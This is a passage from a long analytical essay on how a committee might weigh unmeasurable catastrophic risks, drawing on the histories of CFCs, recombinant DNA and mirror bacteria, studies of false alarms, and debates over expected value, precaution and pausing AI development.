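The case is evidence against dismissing a danger because it exists only in theory. It also shows that a substance can have a second hidden effect. Willi, Ravishankara and colleagues (2021), in *The Precautionary Principle and the Environment*, note that in 1975 the climate scientist Veerabhadran Ramanathan identified CFCs as powerful greenhouse gases. Limiting them to protect ozone therefore slowed global warming too.

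### Recombinant DNA

In 1971 the biologist Robert Pollack learned that Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford planned to combine DNA from a monkey virus with DNA that could enter *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus caused tumours in hamsters. Pollack telephoned Berg to object, and Berg postponed the experiment. By 1974 researchers had a simple method for joining DNA from different species, and Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to defer certain experiments. These included giving bacteria new toxin genes or resistance to antibiotics, and joining DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could multiply in bacteria. Berg and his colleagues acknowledged that the danger was potential and that hardly any data existed.

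Scientists generally complied. In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them biologists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume, with safeguards that were stricter for experiments estimated to be more hazardous. The safeguards included physical barriers and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside a laboratory. The scientists continued to defer the most dangerous experiments. The National Institutes of Health, which funded much of the research in the United States, turned this approach into guidelines in 1976.

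Researchers then tested the fears. In one set of experiments they gave mice bacteria that carried the DNA of a mouse virus, and found that the bacteria were far less likely to cause infection than the virus itself. The National Institutes of Health began relaxing the guidelines at the end of 1978, and most ordinary experiments now need few special precautions. James Watson soon regretted signing the letter.

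In hindsight, the fear of recombinant DNA research was mostly excessive, but the pause delayed the research little. It lasted about seven months, and recombinant bacteria were producing human insulin by 1978. Scientists could act quickly because those who warned of the danger also did the experiments, and most depended on public grants. People who favour pauses in AI development often cite Asilomar, but they need a different reason to expect companies to comply.

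Relaxing the rules was sound because the tests could have revealed a danger. If the mice had fallen ill, regulators would have had good reason to keep the rules. Test results could not end a pause over a philosophical question, such as whether an uploaded person is conscious.

### Mirror bacteria

Many biological molecules come in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a left and a right hand. All known life uses the same form of each of its main building blocks. A mirror bacterium, which nobody has made, would use the opposite forms. Immune systems recognise invaders partly by the shape of their molecules, so they might fail to notice a mirror bacterium. The viruses and microbes that keep ordinary bacteria in check might not be able to attack it. Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) say in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* that even a small initial population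 could spread widely and do irreversible damage.

In his *Opening remarks* (2025) to a workshop at the US National Academies, James Smith of the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund traced the warning about mirror life to a 1992 letter in *Science*. The letter said that mirror life would have built-in immunity to attack by normal life, and that anyone planning to make it should consider this carefully first. Yet in 2019, some 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists who met to suggest projects for the National Science Foundation chose mirror bacteria as a compelling idea, according to *No one’s sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*, an article in *MIT Technology Review*. Specialists can evidently fail to recognize a danger for decades after somebody has explained it in a leading journal.

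In December 2024 an international group of scientists published a paper in *Science* about the risks of mirror bacteria. The paper's main concern, according to the National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026), was that the bacteria might evade the immune systems of humans, animals and plants and cause disease. The Congressional Research Service's *Mirror Life* reports that the paper and a long technical report called for a moratorium and public discussion, and that some scientists consider the technology more than ten years away.

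The response to mirror life has been unusually fast for a technology that does not exist. UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee recommended a global moratorium on creating mirror cells, ECOticias reports. *Danger in the mirror*, in The Biologist, reports that several American funders have said they will not pay for work aimed at making mirror life, while Britain's public research funder has only added the subject to its guidance on research that others might misuse. A determined laboratory could ignore these refusals and recommendations. Scientists also disagree about how much of the preliminary research to restrict, since mirror molecules are not alive and could lead to better drugs.

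Writing for the research organisation RAND in July 2026, Kalra and colleagues want governments to act before the first mirror organism exists. They see little use in adjusting the rules as evidence comes in, because there would be few reliable warning signs and containment might fail with the first successful experiment. They recommend that the United States work with China and other scientific powers, and commit to not making mirror life even if it suspects others are trying.

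The evidence that mirror bacteria would be dangerous is indirect, since nobody can watch one infect an animal without first making one. But researchers can safely test parts of the argument by studying how immune systems respond to mirror molecules, some of which already exist. The warning is also more credible because some of the people who gave it had a stake in the work. Kate Adamala, a biologist in the group, had been trying to build a mirror cell and stopped.

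The later meetings and reports add less support than one might expect from their number. The people who wrote the technical report organise meetings through the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, which also requested the National Academies' workshop. A committee should treat these meetings and reports as discussion of one argument, which may contain a mistake that everybody has repeated.

### How often do warnings prove false?

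The best-known collection of missed warnings is *Late lessons from early warnings*, which Harremoës, Gee and colleagues edited for the European Environment Agency in 2001. It contains 14 case studies, including asbestos and CFCs. The editors chose well-known hazards whose effects people understood by then, and asked each author when the first credible warning came, what regulators did, what this cost, and what others could learn.

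The European Environment Agency's *Introduction* acknowledges that all 14 cases are false negatives, meaning that governments treated something harmful as safe. Many authors had taken part in the events they described, and Farman himself wrote the chapter on CFCs. The editors invited industry representatives to submit false positives, where governments had acted against a danger that turned out not to exist, but found none suitable.

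A collection like this shows how people ignore good warnings, but not what share of warnings are good. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 new technologies are seriously harmful, and that people give early warning of 9 of them but raise similar alarms about 99 of the 990 harmless ones. Only 9 of those 108 warnings, or 1 in 12, are right. A book about only those 9 would make it look as if every warning was about a harm that people could have prevented.

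The agency tried to fill this gap in a second volume. Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms* (2013), searched books, articles and websites and interviewed experts to find cases that somebody had called over-regulation. They found 88. To count a case as a real false alarm, they required that a regulator had acted to reduce the suspected risk, and that later evidence gave at least "high confidence", or 67 per cent, that the risk did not exist. They consulted international scientific reviews first, then national reviews, and then individual studies. Their list of cases divides as follows:

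| Class | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain |
| Evidence still uncertain or disputed | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Alarm, but no regulation | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics defined the risk too narrowly | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk would increase another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| Real false alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

Hansen and Tickner conclude that fear of false alarms is misplaced. They have a point. Critics of regulation supplied most of the examples, presumably their best ones, yet many were poor.

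But the result depends heavily on the classification. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, criticised an earlier version of the study for calling risks "real" when nobody had demonstrated any harm. For example, the study treated deliberately cautious regulatory assumptions as true values, and statistical associations as proof of causation. He argues that such criteria could classify even a non-existent risk as real. Hansen and Tickner acknowledge that other researchers might classify some cases differently.

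The 32 unsettled cases matter even more. Hansen and Tickner classify another 32 cases as either real risks or false alarms, and 4 of those, or 1 in 8, were false alarms. The proportion would fall to 4 in 64, or about 6 per cent, if all the unsettled risks proved real, and rise to 36 in 64, or 56 per cent, if none did. The higher figure is too high because regulators had not acted on all the unsettled cases, but we can't conclude from the study that false alarms are rare.

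The Scientific Alliance, an advocacy group, objected to the definition in a piece that Cambridge Network published. The definition counts a scare as a false alarm only if a regulator acts on it. The group wrongly said that the study treats the link between the MMR vaccine and autism as unsettled, but the MMR case supports its broader complaint. No regulator withdrew the vaccine, yet frightened parents refused it and vaccination rates fell in Britain. Publicising a danger can do this sort of harm even if the law doesn't change.

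Nuclear power is probably the most important disputed case. Some critics say that fear of accidents stopped American utilities from building reactors and left the country dependent on fossil fuels. Hansen and Tickner reply that high costs had reduced orders before the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, and that critics ignore radioactive waste. If cost was the main reason, the case is weak evidence for or against precaution. To the extent that fear contributed, the deaths from burning more coal should be counted among the harms of precaution.

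### What the record leaves out

None of these dangers ended humanity. Asbestos killed enormous numbers of people, but survivors could count the deaths, sue the manufacturers and change the law. A committee can learn from such cases how institutions respond to warnings, but not how likely a new technology is to cause extinction, because nobody would be left to record a case that did.

A philosophical error may leave no event to record. The moral catastrophes Williams describes appear in history books because later generations condemned them. If everyone had uploaded themselves into unconscious computers, the records would describe a successful medical technology, and a future study might count the early objections as a false alarm.

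The harm caused by caution can also be invisible. Doctors can count the people asbestos killed, but nobody can name the people who died because a regulator stopped somebody from inventing a drug. Hansen and Tickner's 88 cases don't include recombinant DNA, one of the best-known examples of scientists restricting work that proved much safer than they feared. Hansen and Tickner also could not have found cases in which fear ended a project before anyone complained.

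### Warning times, reversibility and the cost of caution

The delays in the four cases vary greatly:

| Danger | First credible warning | First substantial response | Broader action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asbestos | 1898 | British dust rules, after 33 years | British ban, after 100 years |
| CFCs | 1974 | American aerosol ban, after 3 or 4 years | Montreal Protocol, after 13 years |
| Recombinant DNA | 1971 | Voluntary pause, after 3 years | American guidelines, after 5 years |
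| Mirror bacteria | 1992 | Call for a moratorium, after 32 years | No treaty yet |

Four cases are too few to give a reliable average. In these four, people acted fastest when those who understood the danger could stop the work themselves, and slowest when companies profited and the victims fell ill decades later. A committee can still check which situation is closer to its own. It should also compare the time that action usually takes with the time available. If somebody could make a mirror bacterium in ten years, and a treaty took 13 years, as it did for CFCs, the treaty would come too late. Kalra and colleagues therefore recommend starting now on measures that take a long time, such as treaties and legislation.

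It also helps to ask how much harm would continue after people stopped. Asbestos was killing about 3,000 people a year in Britain when the country banned it, and the number was rising because of exposures decades earlier. The ozone layer will have taken most of a century to recover. A decision-maker who plans to stop at the first sign of harm must therefore also count the harm that is already on its way by then, which for mirror bacteria could be the whole catastrophe.

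The four confirmed false alarms show that mistaken caution can also do harm. In 1976 a new strain of swine flu infected soldiers at an American army base and killed one of them. Several theories predicted an epidemic, and President Ford decided to vaccinate the entire population. The epidemic never came, but about 40 million people had received the vaccine before officials suspended the programme over reports of a rare nerve disease. By then they knew of 107 cases, including six deaths.

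That was not necessarily a bad decision. The programme was expected to cost about $135 million, while the 1957 flu pandemic had cost the country $7 billion. In purely financial terms, a vaccine that prevented all of that damage would have been worth buying if the chance of a similar pandemic was above about 2 per cent. The mistake was to overlook a cheaper precaution. One adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until the flu began to spread, but the advisory committee never openly discussed this. Some members thought distribution would take too long.

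The swine flu vaccination was an unusual precaution because it exposed millions of people to something new. The response to the other damaging false alarm in health, over food irradiation, was more like a pause. American regulators withdrew permission for irradiated bacon in 1968 after animal studies suggested harm, and did not begin to approve irradiation more widely until the 1980s. This false alarm lasted about 15 years, although Hansen and Tickner suggest that people can correct false alarms quickly. Saccharin, which causes cancer in rats by a mechanism that seems irrelevant to humans, carried warning labels from 1977 until 2000.

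Consumers lost little in either case, because they could buy other sweeteners and producers could keep food clean in other ways. Hansen and Tickner sensibly conclude that people lose less by being cautious when there are good alternatives. A committee should therefore ask what people would use if it stopped the technology, and who would suffer if there were no substitute. The pause in recombinant DNA research lasted only seven months, so it doesn't show what people would lose by giving up a major technology for decades. Nuclear power is the closest example, but people still disagree about whether caution or cost limited its use.

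## Choose a rule for acting on a risk that cannot be measured

The committee that corrected its estimate from 1 in a billion to about 1 in a million still has to decide what to do. Suppose it can allow the experiment now or delay it for a year of further study. It counts the loss of humanity as 1,000,000 units, where one unit is what people lose by waiting a year for the experiment's benefits. Four rules, each with serious defenders, give it different answers:

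| Rule | Answer | What the answer depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | Proceed or delay, depending on a guess | How dangerous a flaw in the safety argument would be |
| Precaution against ruin | Refuse until the developers show it is safe | Whether the harm could be worldwide and permanent |
| Reasoning under unawareness | Perhaps no answer | How much the unforeseen effects of each choice could matter |
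| Proceeding because the future is unpredictable | Proceed | Whether refusing would keep people any safer |

### Multiplying risks by losses

Under the expected value rule, the committee multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability, adds up the results for each option, and chooses the option with the higher total. If a year's study would halve the chance that the safety argument is flawed, delay is worthwhile when

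½ × F × R × L > C

Here F is the chance of a flaw, R is the risk of catastrophe if there is one, L is the loss, and C is the cost of a year's delay. The committee put F and R at 1 in 1,000 each. The left side is then 0.5 units and C is 1 unit, so the committee should go ahead. If R were 1 in 100, the left side would be 5 units and the committee should wait. The decision depends on whether R is above 1 in 500, but nobody can measure R.

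A supporter of the rule can reply that the committee doesn't have to measure R, because it can average over its guesses. If the committee gives the higher figure more than a 1 in 9 chance of being right, the average saving is above 1 unit and it should delay. This is a correct use of the rule, but the committee then has to defend the figure of 1 in 9. Its earlier guesses for F and R ran from 1 in 100 down to 1 in 100,000, so the saving could be anything from 50 units down to 0.00005 units.

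L is also a guess, and it depends on how much future people count. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2024) discusses a calculation in which Bostrom allows a 1 per cent chance that 10⁵⁴ people will one day exist. On that assumption, even the risk of 10⁻⁴⁰ that Mangano mentioned for the LHC would mean an expected loss of a trillion lives, more than a hundred times the number of people alive now. No ordinary benefit of a collider could justify that. The decision would depend on whether cancelling the collider changed some other existential risk by an equally tiny amount, which nobody could know.

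Philosophers use "fanaticism" to mean letting a tiny chance of enormous stakes settle a decision. In a thought experiment called Pascal's mugging, a man who says he is a wizard offers Pascal 1,000 quadrillion happy days in exchange for his wallet. The man is almost certainly lying, but the promised reward is so large that its expected value exceeds that of the wallet. Cremer and Kemp know of no practical and consistent answer to such cases, although they acknowledge good reasons to defend fanaticism. They suggest that researchers ignore dangers below some threshold of plausibility. Under this rule, Pascal could refuse the offer, but a society could also accept thousands of risks that each fell below the threshold and together were large.

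### Refusing to risk ruin

Versions of the precautionary principle differ mainly in who has to prove what. Under the mild version in the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments facing a threat of serious or irreversible damage should not cite a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. This rule stops a government from waiting for proof, but the committee still has to work out which measures are cost-effective.

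The philosopher Huw Price says in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) that, as in ordinary safety work, the more disastrous a failure would be, the less probable it has to be before we can safely ignore it. Hospitals follow this principle when they treat many people for suspected heart attacks that turn out to be something else, because missing a real one is so much worse. In a dispute about extinction, then, those who want to set the danger aside must be far more certain than those who want to investigate it.

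Price also suggests a very crude upper limit on the risk people should accept from AI that could end the species. He takes it from airlines, which make about 100,000 flights a day and have perhaps three serious accidents a year, or about one for every 10 million flights. If the committee adopted the same limit, the reported risk of 1 in a billion would be well below it, but the corrected risk would be ten times too high. A year's study that halved the chance of a flaw would not be enough. The committee would have to reduce that chance to about 1 in 10,000, perhaps by finding a second, independent safety argument.

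Price's principle requires a stricter limit for a worse disaster but does not determine how much stricter. If a serious air accident kills 160 people, extinction would kill about 50 million times as many. A limit made stricter in proportion to the deaths would be 1 in 500 trillion. No argument could show that an experiment met that limit, because any realistic chance of an error in the argument would be larger than the limit itself. The committee can use the principle to decide which dangers deserve study, but it needs another reason for choosing a particular limit.

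*The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (Taleb, Read and colleagues, 2014) defends a much stronger version. If people suspect that an action could severely harm the public's health or the global environment, its proposers must show with near-certainty that it is safe. The paper would apply this rule only to the possibility of ruin, a loss that nobody can recover from, such as a gambler losing his whole fortune or a species going extinct.

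Taleb and colleagues first argue that someone who accepts a small risk of ruin, survives, and then accepts another for the same reason will eventually lose everything. If the world ran a thousand experiments that each carried a 1 in a million risk of ruin, the total risk would be about 0.1 per cent. If it ran a million of them, the risk would be 63 per cent. This is a good reason for a society to limit how many such risks it takes, but it gives less guidance on a single decision. Eventual ruin is certain only if the risks don't shrink fast enough. If every experiment were half as risky as the one before, starting at 1 in a million, the total risk would never exceed 2 in a million. Taleb and colleagues conclude that we must treat any genuine risk of ruin as if ruin were inevitable, which is a stronger claim than the mathematics supports.

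They also argue that harm that lasts forever is infinite, so any chance of it outweighs any finite benefit. But delaying the experiment must also have some tiny chance of leading to ruin, so both options would have infinite expected harm and the committee could not compare them. Under this argument, a risk of 10⁻⁴⁰ would also be exactly as bad as a risk of 1 in 10.

The rule can work without treating any harm as infinite, because in practice Taleb and colleagues sort dangers by type. They ask whether the harm could spread through the whole system, and whether a single extreme event could outweigh all the others combined. Wealth has extremes of this kind, since one person can own more than the poorest two billion, while body weight does not, since no one weighs as much as ten average adults. Harms distributed like wealth are the more dangerous kind. Taleb and colleagues would leave small amounts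 of nuclear energy to ordinary risk management, because the damage from an accident stays local, and they exempt vaccination. But they would severely limit genetically modified crops, which can breed with wild plants and which farmers grow over enormous areas.

Under the same test, a cautious person can still cross the road, despite the complaint that caution would forbid it. A pedestrian's death does not spread to other people, so it does not threaten humanity. We also don't need to worry that scratching one's nose will set off a chain of events that ends life on Earth, because life has survived trillions of small natural disturbances.

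Genetically modified crops show how strict the rule can be. Taleb and colleagues compare growing them to relieve hunger to playing Russian roulette to escape poverty, and they think other policies could feed people. They do not count a few safe years as good evidence of safety, because surviving one round of Russian roulette does not show that the gun is empty. They also see no need to describe how a crop could cause a worldwide disaster, since we can tell that a harm would spread without knowing what it would be. A committee that accepted all this would have to refuse almost any new organism that could spread, whatever was lost by refusing, and it is hard to see what the organism's developers could do to change the committee's mind.

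### Does precaution forbid itself?

Refusing may also be dangerous. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has long argued that a strict precautionary principle forbids every option, including regulation, because every option carries some risk. The philosopher Neil Manson argued similarly in a 2002 paper that if the mere possibility of catastrophe is enough to forbid an action, it is also enough to forbid the precaution. The committee's experiment might have led to a new source of energy that prevented a nuclear war, so the principle would forbid cancelling the experiment as well as running it.

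Taleb and colleagues reply that removing a danger is safer than adding something to counteract it, because every addition has unforeseen effects. The swine flu programme of 1976 supports this, since storing the vaccine would have been safer than injecting it. The argument fits cancelling one experiment, which adds almost nothing, but it is weaker for a worldwide ban, which would add inspectors and some means of enforcement.

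Another reply is to limit when the principle applies. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, in a 2006 paper, borrowed a rule from John Rawls called maximin, under which people choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Gardiner thinks this is reasonable when four conditions hold:

- The people deciding have no reliable probabilities.
- They care little about what they could gain beyond what the cautious option guarantees.
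- The other options have outcomes they could not accept.
- The outcomes they are considering are realistic.

The committee meets the first condition, because R is a guess, and it also meets the third. It may meet the second if the experiment's purpose is to measure a particle's mass more precisely, but not if the experiment could lead to a cure for malaria. The fourth condition excludes the energy source that prevents a war, unless somebody can give grounds for expecting it. The same condition applies to the feared disaster, so the committee must be able to say how a flaw could plausibly lead to it.

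In a 2015 book, the philosopher Daniel Steel added a test of proportionality, which requires a precaution to be consistent and efficient. A precaution is consistent if the version of the precautionary principle that recommends it does not also forbid it. It is efficient if no less burdensome precaution would work equally well. Suppose the committee acts only on dangers that have a known physical mechanism. If the experiment poses such a danger and a year's delay does not, the delay is consistent. But if a second safety argument would take only three months and protect people equally well, the committee should prefer it. When both options pose well-supported threats, the principle cannot consistently recommend either, and people have to compare the threats in some other way.

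These limits keep the principle from forbidding everything, but making it precise creates another problem. Martin Peterson showed that some precise versions are inconsistent with other criteria for good decisions. Some people object that his results don't apply when nobody knows the probabilities or when people cannot compare the values at stake, which is supposedly where the principle is most useful. Stewart (2024) shows in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* that the results extend to both situations.

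A rule that always prefers the option with the lower chance of ruin creates one such conflict. Under that rule, the committee would have to give up a cure for malaria to reduce the risk of extinction by 1 in a trillion. Most people also believe that a large enough benefit can justify a small enough increase in risk, which contradicts the rule. Gardiner's second condition avoids this conflict by applying the rule only when there is little to gain, but precaution then doesn't apply to the technologies people most want.

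### Effects nobody has thought of

So far, the committee has been unsure how likely a catastrophe is. There may also be outcomes it has never thought of, and it can't assign those even a rough probability. Ignoring them seems reckless, but it is hard to see how anyone could plan for them.

Steele and Stefánsson point out in *Beyond Uncertainty* (2021) that people cannot control which possibilities they are unaware of, but apparently learn to recognise the situations in which they are more likely to be surprised by a new one. A committee that knows how the Castle Bravo designers went wrong can expect more surprises from matter under new conditions than from another year of familiar experiments. This gives it some reason to treat the two options differently. The reason is limited because a surprise may be pleasant, and because a ban lasting decades would also put people in a situation they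 had never experienced.

In a 2016 paper, Greaves distinguished two kinds of ignorance about distant effects. When someone decides whether to help a stranger cross the road, the unforeseeable effects of helping and not helping cancel out. Greaves argued that other choices are harder because there are definite reasons on both sides and no clear way to weigh them. Giving out malaria nets, for example, saves children but may also affect population growth and politics for generations. A pause in a major technology is more like giving out nets. It might give researchers time to find a fatal flaw, or it might let a less careful country take the lead.

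*Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* (DiGiovanni, 2025) applies this kind of ignorance to an impartial altruist, who wants to do the most good for everyone, however distant in space or time. This person can't list most of the relevant futures. DiGiovanni argues that they also can't trust an intuition about which strategy is best overall, because nobody knows whether the intuition correctly accounts for the futures left out. They should therefore use a range of values instead of a single estimate, and judge one option better than another only if it is better under every reasonable way of filling in the gaps.

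Suppose the committee thinks that the unforeseen effects of a year's delay could be worth anything from −20 units to +20. This is a modest allowance, because a change of 1 in 50,000 in humanity's chance of survival would be worth 20 units. The delay costs 1 unit, so its net value is as follows:

| Risk if there is a flaw | Foreseen net value of delay | With unforeseen effects | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
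| 1 in 1,000 | −0.5 | −20.5 to +19.5 | None |
| 1 in 100 | +4 | −16 to +24 | None |
| 1 in 10 | +49 | +29 to +69 | Delay |

The difference between the first two rows decided the matter under the expected value rule, but it no longer matters. Even if the committee learned R exactly, it would still have no verdict unless R were much higher. DiGiovanni thinks impartial altruists face this situation whenever they compare strategies, which would include comparing pausing AI with going ahead.

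People who worry about unforeseen effects often favour strategies they consider robust, such as doing more research and avoiding irreversible steps. A pause seems to be one of these strategies, but it is robust only against the problems people have in mind. If they are unaware of most of its consequences, they can't assume that the unknown ones are harmless or cancel out.

According to *Cluelessness*, a summary of the argument on the EA Forum, it implies only that impartial altruism gives no guidance, not that nothing we do matters. A committee can still have other reasons to act. A regulator, for example, has a duty to the people it serves, and it doesn't need to predict an experiment's long-run effects to ask the narrower question of whether the experiment might kill them.

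Another forum post, *A challenge to Premise 1 of the unawareness argument*, questions DiGiovanni's standard for preferring a pause. He holds that we must in some sense expect that ideal versions of ourselves, who could add up every consequence, would judge a pause better. According to the post, we may be able to form this expectation without adding up the consequences ourselves, because it is about what a better-informed judge would conclude. Patients do something similar when they trust a diagnosis they can't check. The comparison is limited, though, because patients can look at a doctor's record, and nobody has a record of being right about the effects of pauses over centuries.

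It is also unclear how coarse someone's understanding has to be before they should suspend judgment. DiGiovanni's conclusion seems most convincing for a decades-long halt to a whole technology, which would change the world in countless ways, and least convincing for a year's delay to a single experiment, where a range of −20 to +20 may be far too wide.

### Going ahead because nobody can predict

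The economist Tyler Cowen also starts from ignorance about the distant future, but he recommends going ahead. In *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023), an essay on his blog Marginal Revolution, he argues that nobody at the start of the printing press or the fossil fuel era had any real idea what would follow. He thinks the right attitude to AI is "radical agnosticism", in which every specific scenario, including extinction, is a distant possibility. He also warns that long arguments about doom are misleading, because destruction is easier to describe than a functioning future society, so people who keep arguing tend to become more pessimistic.

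Ronald Bailey (2023) argues in *Don't 'Pause' A.I. Research*, published in the magazine Reason, that people are terrible at foresight, especially about apocalypses, and that past doomsayers have a long record of being wrong. But experts can also fail to foresee real dangers, as Admiral Leahy did with the atomic bomb, so a poor record of prediction is a reason to distrust confident reassurance as well as confident alarm.

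Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, replied to Cowen in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. The fallacy is to reason that because a situation is completely uncertain, it will be fine. Alexander had trouble finding a stronger version of Cowen's argument, so he considered three possible versions. He tested two of them by imagining that astronomers see a 100-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth.

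**The rate of disasters that kill everyone depends on which past events people count.** Some argue that such disasters are rare, so we should assume AI is safe until we have strong evidence that it isn't. But the right comparison for AI is unclear, just as nobody knows how often alien starships kill everyone on the planets they visit. Humanity has survived a hundred or so major inventions. Alexander instead counts the times a more intelligent species of human ancestor replaced the one before it, which has happened about a dozen times. His example is weak, since a species that evolves into another has not necessarily been killed by it, but it gives a much higher rate.

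**Extinction is only one of many possibilities.** The aliens might be traders, scientists, missionaries or long dead. If someone lists 100 outcomes and gives each the same chance, the chance of extinction is 1 per cent, and adding another 100 outcomes halves it. The number depends on the length of the list, not on any evidence about the aliens.

**Nobody has proved the danger.** Alexander recalls that early in the coronavirus pandemic, doctors said there was no evidence the virus could spread between people. Nobody had studied the question, and the virus turned out to spread that way.

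Alexander concludes that people must make a best guess, and his own is a 33 per cent chance that AI will cause human extinction. He also says that someone who is totally uncertain about a statement should give it a 50 per cent probability. This rule has the same weakness as the list of 100 outcomes, because the answer depends on how people divide the possibilities. Someone with no information could give extinction a 50 per cent chance by dividing the future into extinction and survival, or a 33 per cent chance by dividing it into extinction, a better world and a worse one.

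Alexander's three readings leave out another of Cowen's arguments. Cowen thinks the long period of American dominance and slow technological change is ending anyway, so people can't choose to keep things as they are. He argues that if Americans stop developing AI, they will face the upheaval without its benefits, some of which might help against other existential risks. They might also have to live with Chinese AI, since he sees no prospect of international cooperation.

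This is a better argument because it concerns what refusing would achieve. In the committee's formula, delay is worthwhile only if it reduces the risk. If a rival laboratory will run the same experiment next month, delay doesn't reduce the risk, however large L may be. But the argument no longer rests on radical agnosticism. Cowen has to predict that rivals will continue, that cooperation will fail and that American control will be better. He also expects the benefits of AI to outweigh the harms considerably. He allows that people can predict the short term imperfectly, so he can consistently make the first two predictions, but his forecast about AI's benefits is of the sort he says nobody can make.

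He is also more concerned about the danger than his conclusion suggests, since he supports AI safety research and has funded some of it. His remaining disagreement with Price is largely about the burden of proof. In an interview he posted as *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (2023), he argued that worried people need to make a more convincing case. He also thought they were too willing to reduce freedom and empower the state because of a risk that is far from certain. Price would reply that a danger to everyone's life deserves attention even if it is far from certain. Cowen's point about freedom still matters, because the committee's formula leaves freedom out unless somebody includes it in C.

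### Whose values enter the calculation?

Cremer and Kemp object to the people who usually decide what goes into C and L. They argue that an outlook they call the "techno-utopian approach" dominates research on existential risk. It combines three beliefs: that humans should explore ways of becoming something greater, that the best outcome is the one with the most total wellbeing, and that the far future can matter more than the present. Few people hold all three. In a survey that Cremer and Kemp cite, less than a quarter of philosophers accepted consequentialism, the family of theories that includes the belief about total wellbeing.

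These beliefs affect both sides of the calculation. Cremer and Kemp read Bostrom's definition to mean that humanity would have suffered an existential catastrophe if it lived sustainably and fairly for a billion years without major technological progress. Anyone who accepts this must count a permanent halt to technology as a loss nearly as large as L. Someone content with that quieter future might count it as almost nothing, so the two could agree on F and R and still disagree about whether to stop.

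Cremer and Kemp also fear that a government could use an enormous value for L to justify almost any emergency measure. They note that the danger of nuclear war led the United States to give one person, the president, the power to launch its nuclear weapons. They cite a study of natural disasters which found that more people died when leaders used more emergency powers, even after allowing for the severity and size of the disaster.

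They want ordinary citizens to discuss proposals in assemblies and approve them before they take effect. They expect this to produce better judgements as well as fairer ones, because groups whose members think in different ways can outperform groups of individually better experts. That seems plausible when people disagree about values. It is less clear that an assembly would notice a flaw in nuclear physics or a mistake about consciousness. Future generations and people in other countries would also have no vote. A sensible division of labour would have citizens decide how much they would give up for safety and what proof they require, and have independent scientists estimate ranges for F and R and publish them.

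The committee can rely on expected value when every defensible guess leads to the same decision, as is nearly true in the uploading example. A 20 per cent chance that everyone will die is an expected loss of 200,000 units, so even if each year of waiting meant losing 1,000 units, it would be worth waiting up to two centuries for an answer. When the guesses lead to different decisions, precaution is the better rule, provided that the harm would be worldwide and permanent, that somebody can describe a realistic way for it to happen, and that people would lose little by refusing the technology. Mirror bacteria seem to meet these conditions, since researchers could develop drugs from mirror molecules without making a living mirror cell.

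Unawareness is more useful for checking a decision than for making one. It gives the committee a reason not to trust a narrow margin when a choice would have large effects that nobody has studied. The committee can use Cowen's argument for going ahead only if there is good evidence that someone else would create the same danger anyway.

The committee should probably wait the year before running its own experiment. Its best guesses favor going ahead now, but even a 1 in 9 chance that a flaw is ten times more dangerous than it thinks would be enough to favor waiting. Waiting would do little harm, and the committee could still run the experiment later. It would have much less reason to wait if a competitor were ready to run the experiment next month, or if patients were dying for lack of the results.

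## Decide when to pause and for how long

The committee can still cancel its experiment because nobody depends on it yet, but most technologies become harder to stop as they spread. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described this dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, a government could easily change or stop it but doesn't know enough about its effects to see why it should. By the time the harm is obvious, jobs, habits and other technologies depend on it, and change is slow and expensive. In Collingridge's example, a British royal commission that studied cars in the early twentieth century thought their worst problem was the dust they threw up from untarred roads.

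A hidden danger makes the dilemma worse, because the harm may never become obvious, or may do so only when it kills everyone. A government that waits to learn more could therefore lose its power to act without ever learning that it needed to. Pausing early preserves that power, but people will understand the danger better only if they use the time to study it.

### Delay pays only if people learn from it

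*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, models how quickly to adopt a new technology that might cause a disaster. In the model, the technology makes each industry that adopts it more productive, but after a disaster some of those industries cannot go back to the old technology. Society learns about the danger over time. The best policy is usually to adopt the technology slowly at first and faster later, as people become more confident that it is safe. If the damage would be large and would grow with the technology's productivity, society should adopt a faster-improving technology more slowly.

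A simpler example shows why learning matters so much. Suppose a technology is worth 100 units if it is safe and costs 300 if it is not, and there is a 20 per cent chance that it is not. Adopting it now is worth 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 300, or 20 units on average. Waiting a year reduces the benefit to 95. If people learn nothing in that year and then go ahead, they get 16 units, so they have simply lost 4. But if they have a chance *q* of finding the flaw when there is one, and they cancel the technology when they find it, waiting is worth

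16 + 60*q*

which is more than 20 if *q* is above 1 in 15. A pause can therefore be worthwhile even if it will probably fail to reveal the danger.

This result depends on the harm being permanent. If people could withdraw the technology once it started doing damage, and so lost only 30 units instead of 300, adopting it now would be worth 74 units. Waiting a year would then be better only if it gave them more than a two-thirds chance of finding the flaw.

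*q* varies greatly from one danger to another. Biologists could test their fears about recombinant DNA on mice, so a short pause had a good chance of revealing a problem. Asbestos diseases take decades to appear, so watching a few workers for a year would have revealed almost nothing. For uploading, *q* is zero however long the trial lasts, and only better philosophy could raise it.

Unlike a complete stop, the gradual adoption that Acemoglu and Lensman describe lets people learn things they can learn only by using a technology. But it is safe only if limited use can do only limited harm. Releasing a few mirror bacteria, for example, might be as bad as releasing many.

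### What waiting costs

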